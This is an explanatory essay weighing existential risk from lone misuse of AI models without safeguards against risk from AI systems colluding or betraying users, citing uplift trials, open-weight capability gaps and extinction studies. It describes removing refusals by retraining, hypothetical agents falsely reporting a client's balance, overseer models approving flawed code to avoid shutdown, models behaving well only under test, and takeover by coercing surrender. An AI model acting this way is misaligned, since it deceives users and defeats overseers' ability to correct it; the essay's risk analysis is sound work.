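# Individual misuse of AI without safeguards and coordination among AI systems: which is the greater existential risk?

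## What exactly is being compared?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models can write software, answer expert questions in biology and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Researchers who study how such models might cause a disaster usually sort the dangers by whether a person intends the harm. They call it misuse when someone uses a model to hurt others, and loss of control when an AI system acts in ways that nobody intended and that people cannot stop. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) separates "malicious use" from "rogue AIs" in this way, and also covers the dangers of competitive races and of accidents inside the organisations that build AI.

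The division has lasted, although some researchers object that the line between misuse and loss of control is blurred. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from over 100 experts, still puts malicious use under one heading and loss of control under another, malfunctions. Its third heading, systemic risks, covers harm from the way society adopts AI, such as mass unemployment.

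Some researchers think that a malicious person with an unrestricted AI model may kill a great many people but adds little to the risk of human extinction. An unrestricted model is one whose safeguards are absent, removed or ineffective for that person. These researchers see a larger danger in AI systems that work together against people or turn on those they serve. Others think that a single malicious person with a capable enough model could be just as dangerous.

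### The claim and its premises

In its strongest form the claim rests on three premises:

1. One person with an unrestricted model can at most cause a disaster from which humanity recovers.
2. AI systems that coordinate with one another, or betray their users, could cause a disaster from which humanity does not recover.
3. Such a disaster is likely enough to outweigh whatever risk of extinction or permanent ruin individual misuse adds.

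The existential risk from any source is the chance that it causes a disaster, multiplied by the chance that humanity never recovers from that disaster. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that somebody uses AI to kill millions, and that humanity never recovers from one such disaster in a thousand. The existential risk from individual misuse is then 0.05%. If there is also a 1% chance that AI systems permanently seize control, that carries twenty times the existential risk of the mass killing, although the mass killing is fifty times as likely. But if humanity never recovers from one mass killing in twenty, individual misuse is the greater existential risk, at 2.5%.

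The comparison depends heavily on how firm the limit is on the harm one person can do. If that limit were absolute, individual misuse would add nothing to existential risk, and even a remote chance of AI systems seizing control would make coordination the greater risk. But it is hard to be certain of such a limit. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) points out that when an analysis finds a disaster extremely improbable, most of the remaining risk may lie in the chance that the analysis is wrong. Someone who is 95% sure that no individual could end humanity, or that AI systems will never seize control, still has to account for the other 5%.

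### Global and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills millions of people or more but that humanity can recover from. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a lasting loss of control over its own future.

The gap between them is easy to underestimate. A pandemic that killed 30 million people would be horrific, but it would kill less than 0.4% of the 8.2 billion people alive. Bostrom observes that the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust barely show on a graph of world population over the past century. Some definitions of a global catastrophe require far more than millions of deaths. *Risk Decomposition*, an introductory text on AI risk, sets the threshold at roughly a tenth of the world's population, or 820 million people today. The choice of threshold doesn't affect the claim,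 which depends on whether humanity could recover rather than on how many people die.

The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he saw it between the two wars. With today's population, a war that killed 99% would leave 82 million survivors, whose descendants might rebuild and carry on for as long as the Earth stays habitable. A war that killed everyone would also prevent all those future lives.

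Not everyone shares Parfit's weighting. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that some theories of population ethics do not clearly imply that early extinction would be enormously bad. Someone who counted only the deaths of people now living would consider extinction about 270 times as bad as the pandemic that kills 30 million, and might reasonably worry more about the pandemic if it were a thousand times as likely. The greater existential risk is therefore not necessarily the danger that deserves more effort.

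A catastrophe can also be existential without causing extinction. Greaves's examples include a pandemic or nuclear war that leaves a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. An individual attacker would therefore not have to kill everyone to cause an existential catastrophe. *Risk Decomposition* cites an argument that such a collapse is possible but extremely improbable.

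The Black Death lends some support to the ceiling, because humanity recovered from it. Estimates of its toll differ widely. *Risk Decomposition* puts it at about a tenth of all people then alive, while Hendrycks and colleagues put it at 200 million, which they equate with four billion deaths today. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless reject the ceiling. They write that engineered pandemics could threaten humanity's existence, because an attacker could design a pathogen to be deadlier or to spread more easily than anything in nature.

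Calling any disaster recoverable or unrecoverable also means making a forecast, whether it is a plague or a takeover by AI systems. Greaves remarks that if a totalitarian regime took over the world with the help of AI, an observer soon afterwards could not be certain whether its rule was permanent.

### Safeguards, agents and betrayal

Safeguards are measures that keep a model from helping with harm: trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, account monitoring, and limits on who has access. For example, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. Removing safeguards matters only to the extent that the model then provides uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with it than with other available means. If a novice could get equally far with an internet search, the model provides no uplift, even if its answers are fluent.

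An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are public, so anyone can download, run and retrain it. Meta, for example, cannot recall the copies of Llama 3.1 that people have already downloaded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones, depending on the capability, and describes their safeguards as relatively easy to remove. A malicious individual may therefore be able to use an unguarded model next year to do much of what a closely guarded model can do this year. By then, defenders will have more capable models than the attacker's.

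An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent asked to arrange a business trip might compare flights, fill in the forms and pay.

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developer or user did not intend. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nobody had to be malicious for this to happen. The extreme case of misalignment is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes.

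Betrayal is narrower than misalignment. An AI system betrays the user or developer it works for when it knowingly acts against their instructions or interests. For example, a bookkeeping agent might move a client's money elsewhere and report that the balance was unchanged. The false report shows that the agent had the information and concealed it, which distinguishes this case from one where an agent loses the same money through an arithmetic error. Acting "knowingly" in this sense need not imply consciousness.

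AI systems coordinate when they adjust their actions to one another, either by exchanging messages or by predicting what the others will do. Most coordination is harmless, and developers often build it in. Collusion is coordination that is hidden from, or forbidden by, the people responsible for the systems, so a system that betrays its user on its own is not colluding. For example, two models would be colluding if one was assigned to check the other's code, found a flaw, and approved the code anyway so that neither would be shut down.

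Sources classify cooperation among AI systems differently, which can mislead readers. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tests for "collusion" by studying groups of AI agents that cooperate to defraud people. If a criminal had ordered the fraud, the agents would be obeying the person in charge, and it would be a case of misuse. Shanghai AI Lab puts collusion under systemic risk, whereas *Risk Decomposition* puts cooperation among AI systems under misalignment. A figure for "misalignment risk" may therefore include or exclude such cooperation, depending on whose categories the forecaster had in mind.

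### Which people, and which AI systems

In this claim, individual misuse means deliberate harm by one person or a small group, without the resources of a state or laboratory, using an AI that does what it is told. An example is a graduate student with a grudge who uses a downloaded model to hurt people.

A well-funded group can hire specialists, rent premises and try again after a failure. The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released poison on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the cult wanted to bring about the end of the world, and its attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. Even an organised group therefore fell far short of its ambition. People disagree about how much AI could narrow that gap, and for whom.

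Governments and laboratory insiders are a separate case. Hendrycks and colleagues report that fifteen countries are known to have run biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century. An insider at an AI company may have access to models that the public has never seen, and the computing power to run thousands of copies. People in such positions could also do permanent damage without killing many people, for instance by using AI surveillance to make a dictatorship impossible to overthrow. That would be misuse, and on Greaves's account also an existential catastrophe, but it would not refute the claim, which does not cover dictators. Claiming that misuse of every kind is the smaller existential risk would be much bolder.

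These boundaries may shift. If an unrestricted agent could do the work of a team of specialists, a lone attacker would begin to resemble a well-funded group, at least in work done on a computer. People who reject the claim are thinking of this possibility.

The risk from coordination among AI systems depends a good deal on which systems are coordinating. Copies of one model have the same parameters, so they tend to respond alike to the same situation and might act together without exchanging messages. For example, a thousand copies of a coding agent could all leave the same back door in the programs they write.

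Different models from one developer share less, but they often work side by side. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally. This oversight would fail if the overseeing model hid the other model's misbehavior.

Coordination looks hardest to establish among models from rival developers, because they are trained separately and their owners each have a motive to expose the other's failures. It might also be hardest to detect there. If one company's purchasing agent and another company's sales agent secretly agreed to cooperate, neither developer would see both sides of the arrangement. Evidence about copies of one model does not show that rival models would coordinate. People who hope to use one company's AI to contain another's are relying on rival models not to do so.

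### How bad, how likely, how much warning

The main difference in severity is that an AI system, unlike a virus, could notice people's efforts to recover and plan around them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) lists the ability to stop people from taking countermeasures among the capabilities needed for loss of control. This ability is the best reason for treating AI takeover as harder to reverse than a pandemic of the same initial size. The reason is weaker if the person misusing AI uses an AI agent as the weapon.

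The likelihood of an attack depends on whether someone is both willing and able to carry it out. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and they expect AI to multiply that number. Loss of control requires AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and the opportunity to do so, but no malicious person. Experts disagree widely about how probable it is. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control. By July the Singapore Consensus described behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical obstacle to safety testing.

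The two risks may also differ in how much warning they give. A warning shot is a smaller disaster that comes before a larger one of the same kind and could prompt people to prevent it. Nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards, so any lesson has to come from something smaller. A failed or limited biological attack could serve as a warning shot, as could an early case of AI systems colluding, provided that people noticed it and acted. A successful attack might leave little time to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus had infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. With AI systems, the warning signs may be harder to notice in the first place. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests, so a system could behave well when tested and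 differently once in use.

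## What can a person do with an AI whose safeguards are gone?

Developers protect a model partly by training it and partly by controlling who can use it. The training rewards the model for refusing harmful requests. It adjusts the same parameters that hold everything else the model has learned, so further training can undo it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that this takes little money or effort when the parameters are public. People who retrain a model for a harmless purpose sometimes weaken its refusals without noticing.

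Training a model to stop refusing requests need not make it less capable. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI removed the refusals from gpt-oss, the company's open-weight large language model (LLM), through further training. The retrained model complied with nearly every unsafe request and maintained its performance on general tests.

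Filters, monitoring and access limits, which don't depend on the model's own behaviour, work for a closed model, meaning one whose parameters the company keeps private. The company can also ban users or withdraw the model. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also vet people before giving them access to advanced capabilities. But a downloaded copy runs on the user's own machine, where the developer can't see how it is used. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes a model's parameters gives up these controls permanently. Licences are a weak substitute. Meta's licence terms prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues note allegations that its models were used for Chinese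 military purposes anyway.

A malicious person may not need to remove the safeguards from recent open-weight models, at least for cyberattacks. AISI's evaluators met only occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, and got past them easily. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped British and American government testers with offensive cyber operations without refusing.

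### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

The best model that an ordinary person can use without any supervision is roughly the best open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index of general capability. In May 2026 it reported that the leading open-weight models had trailed the leading closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, according to the summaries in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the average delay was about three months. Open-weight models are keeping up, but these two figures are not evidence that they are about to overtake closed ones.

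In July 2026, AISI published a study of cyber capabilities alone. It used 70 short tasks, from ones a technically minded beginner could manage to ones that require ten years of experience. It also ran longer tests in simulated computer networks, including a 32-step attack on a fictional company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models that had come out four months earlier. On the long attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

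It isn't clear that the gap has kept narrowing. AISI warns that its figure does not predict whether open-weight models will soon match the unusually large jumps in cyber capability made in April 2026 by two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 later beat GLM-5.2 but, The Decoder reports, still trailed the American leaders by a wide margin. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the cyber delay at 6 to 7 months on its own index. A delay measured in months can also mislead when progress is uneven, because a model four months behind may be slightly or much less capable.

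Cost is not much of an obstacle. AISI estimated that one long run in its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone running everything at home would need a smaller model, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the most advanced models within a year.

The delay gives defenders time to prepare. A software company with access to the strongest closed models can use them to find and fix flaws in its products before attackers have an equally capable unrestricted model. Open-weight models can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026.

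But a fix protects users only once they install it. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, using fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A software maker with several months' head start can therefore lose it in the few days between publishing a fix and getting it to users. Hospitals and small firms, which often update slowly, are probably worse off than browser makers.

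The same delay is likely to be less useful in biology, because vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and disease surveillance take years to build, whereas a security update can protect software much sooner. The length of the delay is also less certain in biology, since AISI cautions against applying its cyber figures to other capabilities.

### What happened when OpenAI retrained its own model for harm

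Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company retrained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cyberattacks. They wanted to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Other developers had mostly reported how often their open-weight models refused unsafe requests, but Wallace and colleagues thought this was the wrong test because a determined attacker would retrain the model first.

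The study assumes an attacker with expertise in machine learning, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and it notes that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of the data. It is therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate the danger of misuse by individuals, as opposed to wealthy organisations.

They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below "High", a level in its safety policy. A model reaches High in biology if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. They also compared the result with open-weight models that anyone could already download, including DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, since a new release adds little risk if attackers can already get something equally good.

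The retraining substantially improved the model's performance in biology, partly because it stopped refusing requests and partly because it became more capable. It still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and it was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1. The retraining made little difference in cybersecurity. Neither the retrained model nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and most failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time or stopping too soon, which additional training on hacking did not fix.

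Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not substantially advance them. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model. Although OpenAI was judging its own product, the comparison if anything overestimated what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not retrain the rival open-weight models and so underestimated what an attacker could already do with them.

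A larger problem with "small added risk" is that it can be true of every release in a long series. If each new open-weight model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, no single release looks reckless, but after ten releases attackers have a much more dangerous model than they started with. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and recommend that developers also consider the total risk.

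Open-weight models have improved since then. On Epoch AI's general index, gpt-oss scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores 151.6, although its margin of error overlaps with o3's. General capability is not the same as skill in biology, but the OpenAI study's reassuring result was about one model in the summer of 2025, and it probably no longer holds for the best open-weight models.

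### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

If refusals are so easy to remove, developers could instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous material by filtering it out of the training data, the text from which a model acquires its knowledge. An attacker would then have to teach the model that material, which should be harder than removing its refusals.

OpenAI tried a mild form of this. It filtered hazardous biological content out of the data for gpt-oss and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. To measure the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general abilities and no such cut. The two performed about equally in biology, though the researchers had expected o4-mini to do better.

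When only half of a subject is removed, however, a model can still learn a lot of biology from the rest. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) reports better results from a more thorough attempt. Models trained from scratch on data without text about biological threats still lacked knowledge of the subject after considerable hostile retraining. They could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool.

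Filtering therefore protects best against a person who doesn't know what to look for, and less against someone who can find the right documents but needs help understanding them. It also removes biology that is useful for making vaccines and medicines. It only works if every leading developer of open-weight models does it, since an attacker will otherwise choose an unfiltered model.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

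*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

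The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their only instruction was safety training and an introduction to AI tools. They attempted five tasks that together resemble recreating a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial involved no dangerous pathogen. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without their usual safety filters, so the conditions were fairly close to those of someone with an unrestricted model. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

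The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet group, so they overestimated both how much the AI would help and how capable novices would be.

With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. They therefore pooled the results of all the tasks after the fact. This second analysis suggests that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. A tenfold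 increase therefore looks very unlikely for the models and novices in this trial.

Other results suggest that the AI was of some use. Participants who had it got further through the procedures at 21 of 22 intermediate stages. In one of the more basic tasks, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. But people who used the AI more did not do better at that task, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that they were missing out.

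The results are very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on written problems relevant to biological security as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

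These results are compatible because a correct answer is enough to pass a written test, but a laboratory procedure based on that answer can still fail for many practical reasons. A novice also can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. The laboratory trial is the better guide to what an individual could do in mid-2025, because an attacker has to carry out the physical work successfully.

### Would later models change the result?

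A null result with the models of mid-2025 is weak evidence about those of late 2026. One of the trial's authors notes in an article for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, that leading developers released four new models during the trial. He proposes repeating such trials about twice a year. The first cost $1.9 million, but he considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

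The result of a new trial would depend on why the AI group failed in the first one. Better models might not help much if the participants received good advice and lacked the skill to carry it out, but would help if the advice was wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI and found that it often gave them incorrect advice. The 2026 models they examined were more accurate. The trial is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting barrier, because the models' mistakes were part of what protected the public in 2025.

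The other part is what biologists call tacit knowledge, the practical know-how gained by doing the work. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that it is a weak defence, because the simplest route to biological harm takes only foundational laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the participants without AI mastered one of the basic tasks, more than the researchers had expected. But very few people in either group completed the whole core sequence, even though the researchers had given them a working laboratory, supplies and eight weeks of paid time. A lone attacker would have to obtain all of that without attracting attention, and then do much more than the participants did.

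The trial may also have understated what AI can do. Participants could use it only during their four-hour sessions, and 40% of those who had it never showed it a picture of their work. An obsessive attacker would presumably be more diligent. The trial also provides no evidence about people who already have laboratory training. They can recognise bad advice and ask better questions, so a model may be more useful to them than to a beginner. If only trained people can act on a model's advice, though, there are fewer people to stop. A METR author considers trials with teams of experts essential but much harder to run.

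### How developers rate their own models

Developers have become less confident that their models are harmless in biology. Anthropic distinguishes two levels of danger. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, a model at the lower level, CB-1, can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use existing chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The higher level, CB-2, concerns new weapons.

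The notes report that Mythos Preview had likely reached CB-1 in the spring of 2026. In July Anthropic said that it was treating Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 too, but not as CB-2. These ratings look more worrying than the result of the laboratory trial, which found no significant help for people of roughly the kind that CB-1 describes. Part of the difference comes from a year of progress, and part from the purpose of the rating, since a company deciding on safeguards before a release has good reason to act on a danger that it can't rule out. A CB-1 rating is therefore not evidence that a novice using the model has ever completed the physical work.

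ConductAtlas, a service that records changes in companies' published terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to describe assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Read literally, however, the new wording is stricter, because a model could greatly help such a team without being able to replace the best specialists. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2, but said in June 2026 that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

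Outsiders can only partly check these judgements. Reviewers at MCNAIR examined the public evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that a later model, Mythos 5.1, is also below CB-2. They noted that the assessment relies heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. Such evaluations are slow and hard for other groups to repeat.

Government testing supports the developers' concern about knowledge, though not about finished weapons. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first matched PhD-holding experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and now outperform them by up to 60%. AISI also found that models are increasingly able to help in real time during laboratory work, where the novices of 2025 got stuck.

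For a person acting alone, CB-1 is the threshold that matters, because CB-2 concerns what a well-resourced team could do. The models that Anthropic places at CB-1 are closed and have safeguards. If open-weight models trailed closed ones in biology by the 4 to 7 months that AISI measured in cyber, one comparable to Mythos Preview would be available to everyone by about the end of 2026. The month is very uncertain because this estimate extrapolates from a different field. But the safeguards on closed models only delay individuals' access to this capability, and apparently not by much.

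Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, considers the net effect of chatbots on today's biological risk relatively limited, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. He thinks this could change with models that learn directly from genetic data instead of text. Such models can already propose genomes for viruses that have never existed in nature. At least for now, using them takes expertise, so they matter more to the risk from states and expert groups than to the risk from a lone novice.

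### Criminals, spies and cyberattacks

Most of the documented misuse so far involves organised groups, many of which used ordinary commercial models with the safeguards in place. A University of Cambridge study from July 2026, reported by the Irish Times, found that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for propaganda, combat operations and designing explosive devices, although the developers prohibit any use for terrorism. Safeguards that stop most requests can still let through enough to be useful, particularly when a request looks innocent by itself.

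According to enikos.gr, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked several attempts by people who may have wanted to use pathogens as weapons. Some of the requests appeared to come from state laboratories. Anthropic could notice them because they passed through its own computers. If the same people had asked a downloaded model the same questions, no company would have known. The public record of misuse is therefore likely to be most incomplete for open-weight models.

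In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the clearest case of AI doing an attacker's work rather than advising on it. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few of them. People still chose the targets and made the main decisions. This was a state operation and not individual misuse, but it shows that an AI agent can already do much of a hacking team's work.

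Capabilities have risen quickly since then. In August 2025 Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was clearly below High in cybersecurity. In 2026 OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the level above High. Astra is a closed model, so a lone attacker would have to wait for an open-weight equivalent. Based on the delays that AISI and Epoch AI measured, that might take less than a year.

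Test results still somewhat overstate what an attacker could do. AISI's simulated networks have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Repeated failure is also riskier for an attacker on a live system than in a test. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their retrained model would need 367 attempts to have a 75% chance of solving a typical professional-level hacking problem, which would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden. Newer models need fewer attempts, but they will also face defenders who have AI. People disagree about whether attackers or defenders benefit more from AI. The Next Web quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. His critic Papadatos replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

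Even a very successful cyberattack would be far from causing extinction. Cyberattacks harm people only by disrupting what computers control. An attack that shut down a country's hospitals, power stations and payment systems could kill many thousands of people, and many more if the power stayed off for months. To threaten humanity as a whole, it would have to disable very different systems in nearly every country and keep them disabled while millions of people tried to repair them, restore backups or go back to working by hand. Unlike a contagious disease, it would also not reach the communities that depend least on computers. A cyberattack could more plausibly lead to something worse by setting off another kind of disaster, such as a war between nuclear powers.

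## Could one such person cause an existential catastrophe?

To cause an existential catastrophe, an attacker would have to kill everyone or leave the survivors permanently unable to rebuild. An attacker could kill more people than any terrorist in history and still leave almost everyone alive. The world's 8.2 billion people live in every climate and on thousands of islands. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the academic literature, describes extinction as something that may seem unlikely but that nobody can rule out.

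### What it would take to kill everyone

In 2025 three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study called *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led it, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for scenarios that would disprove it. They set aside whether an AI would want to kill people and asked only whether it could kill everyone, not just cause civilisation to collapse, using nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate heating of the climate.

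Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that even if an AI launched every nuclear warhead in the world, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. Nine countries own a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Pathogens were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, it would have to kill more than 99.9999%. The team thought that somebody could probably design pathogens with a death rate close to 100%. The main obstacle was reaching every community, because some would isolate themselves. According to passages of the study in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if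 AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers could neither determine whether this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

The climate scenario came closest to refuting their hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world produces each year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. Making that much would take an enormous industry, which the attacker would have to hide from international monitors. No individual could do this with anything like today's technology, and the researchers found it unclear how AI would help.

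They identified four things that an AI would need in any of these scenarios: the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while concealing its plans, and the ability to keep working once nobody was left to maintain it. A malicious person could supply the aim. The last requirement is a problem for a lone attacker too, because somebody would have to go after the survivors once transport, electricity and communications had failed, and by then the attacker would probably be dead or stranded.

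RAND's study is good evidence that one person would find it extremely hard to kill everyone. It is weaker evidence that one person couldn't cause an existential catastrophe, because that also includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The researchers observe, in another passage quoted by The Sociable, that a drastically reduced population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. If a plague left 800,000 people scattered around the world, a volcanic winter that humanity would survive today might kill them all.

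### Losing control first

Critics of the study reply that an AI takeover needn't begin with mass killing. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's 9 million inhabitants. If AI systems could force or persuade humanity into a similar surrender, they could bring about extinction later, by any method and as slowly as they liked, because nobody could stop them. By this reasoning, the RAND researchers answered a harder question than the one that matters, because they calculated what it would take to kill everyone while people were still free to resist.

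This objection is a good reason not to let the study reassure us about AI takeover, but a much weaker reason to worry about a lone attacker. The Dutch surrendered to an army that could bomb other cities and then govern the country. Someone who releases a pathogen can't govern the survivors, who would remain free to isolate themselves, develop vaccines and rebuild. The attacker could govern them only through AI agents, and the disaster would then resemble an AI takeover started by a human.

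The critics also point out that the researchers examined only three threats, and that a more capable AI might find others. This is relevant to individual misuse because a person with an obedient AI could use whatever it found.

### A world in which mass destruction is easy

The best-known case for worrying about individuals is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and we cannot uninvent a technology.

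Bostrom illustrates this with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had required only glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could have tried to keep the discovery secret, but any capable physics student would eventually have worked it out. Governments could have banned physics research or confiscated glass, but neither would have worked for long. Bostrom thinks individuals would sooner or later have destroyed many cities, whether out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what would happen.

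In this scenario, hundreds of people would each destroy a city. None of them could destroy civilisation alone, since that would mean building hundreds of bombs and getting them to hundreds of cities without being caught. The first premise of the claim is that one person can at most cause a disaster from which humanity recovers. That could be true of every attacker, and individual misuse as a whole would still be an existential risk if the disasters came faster than people could recover from them.

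Bostrom then considers weapons that are harder to make. If five people with some skill needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one such group anywhere would have to succeed.

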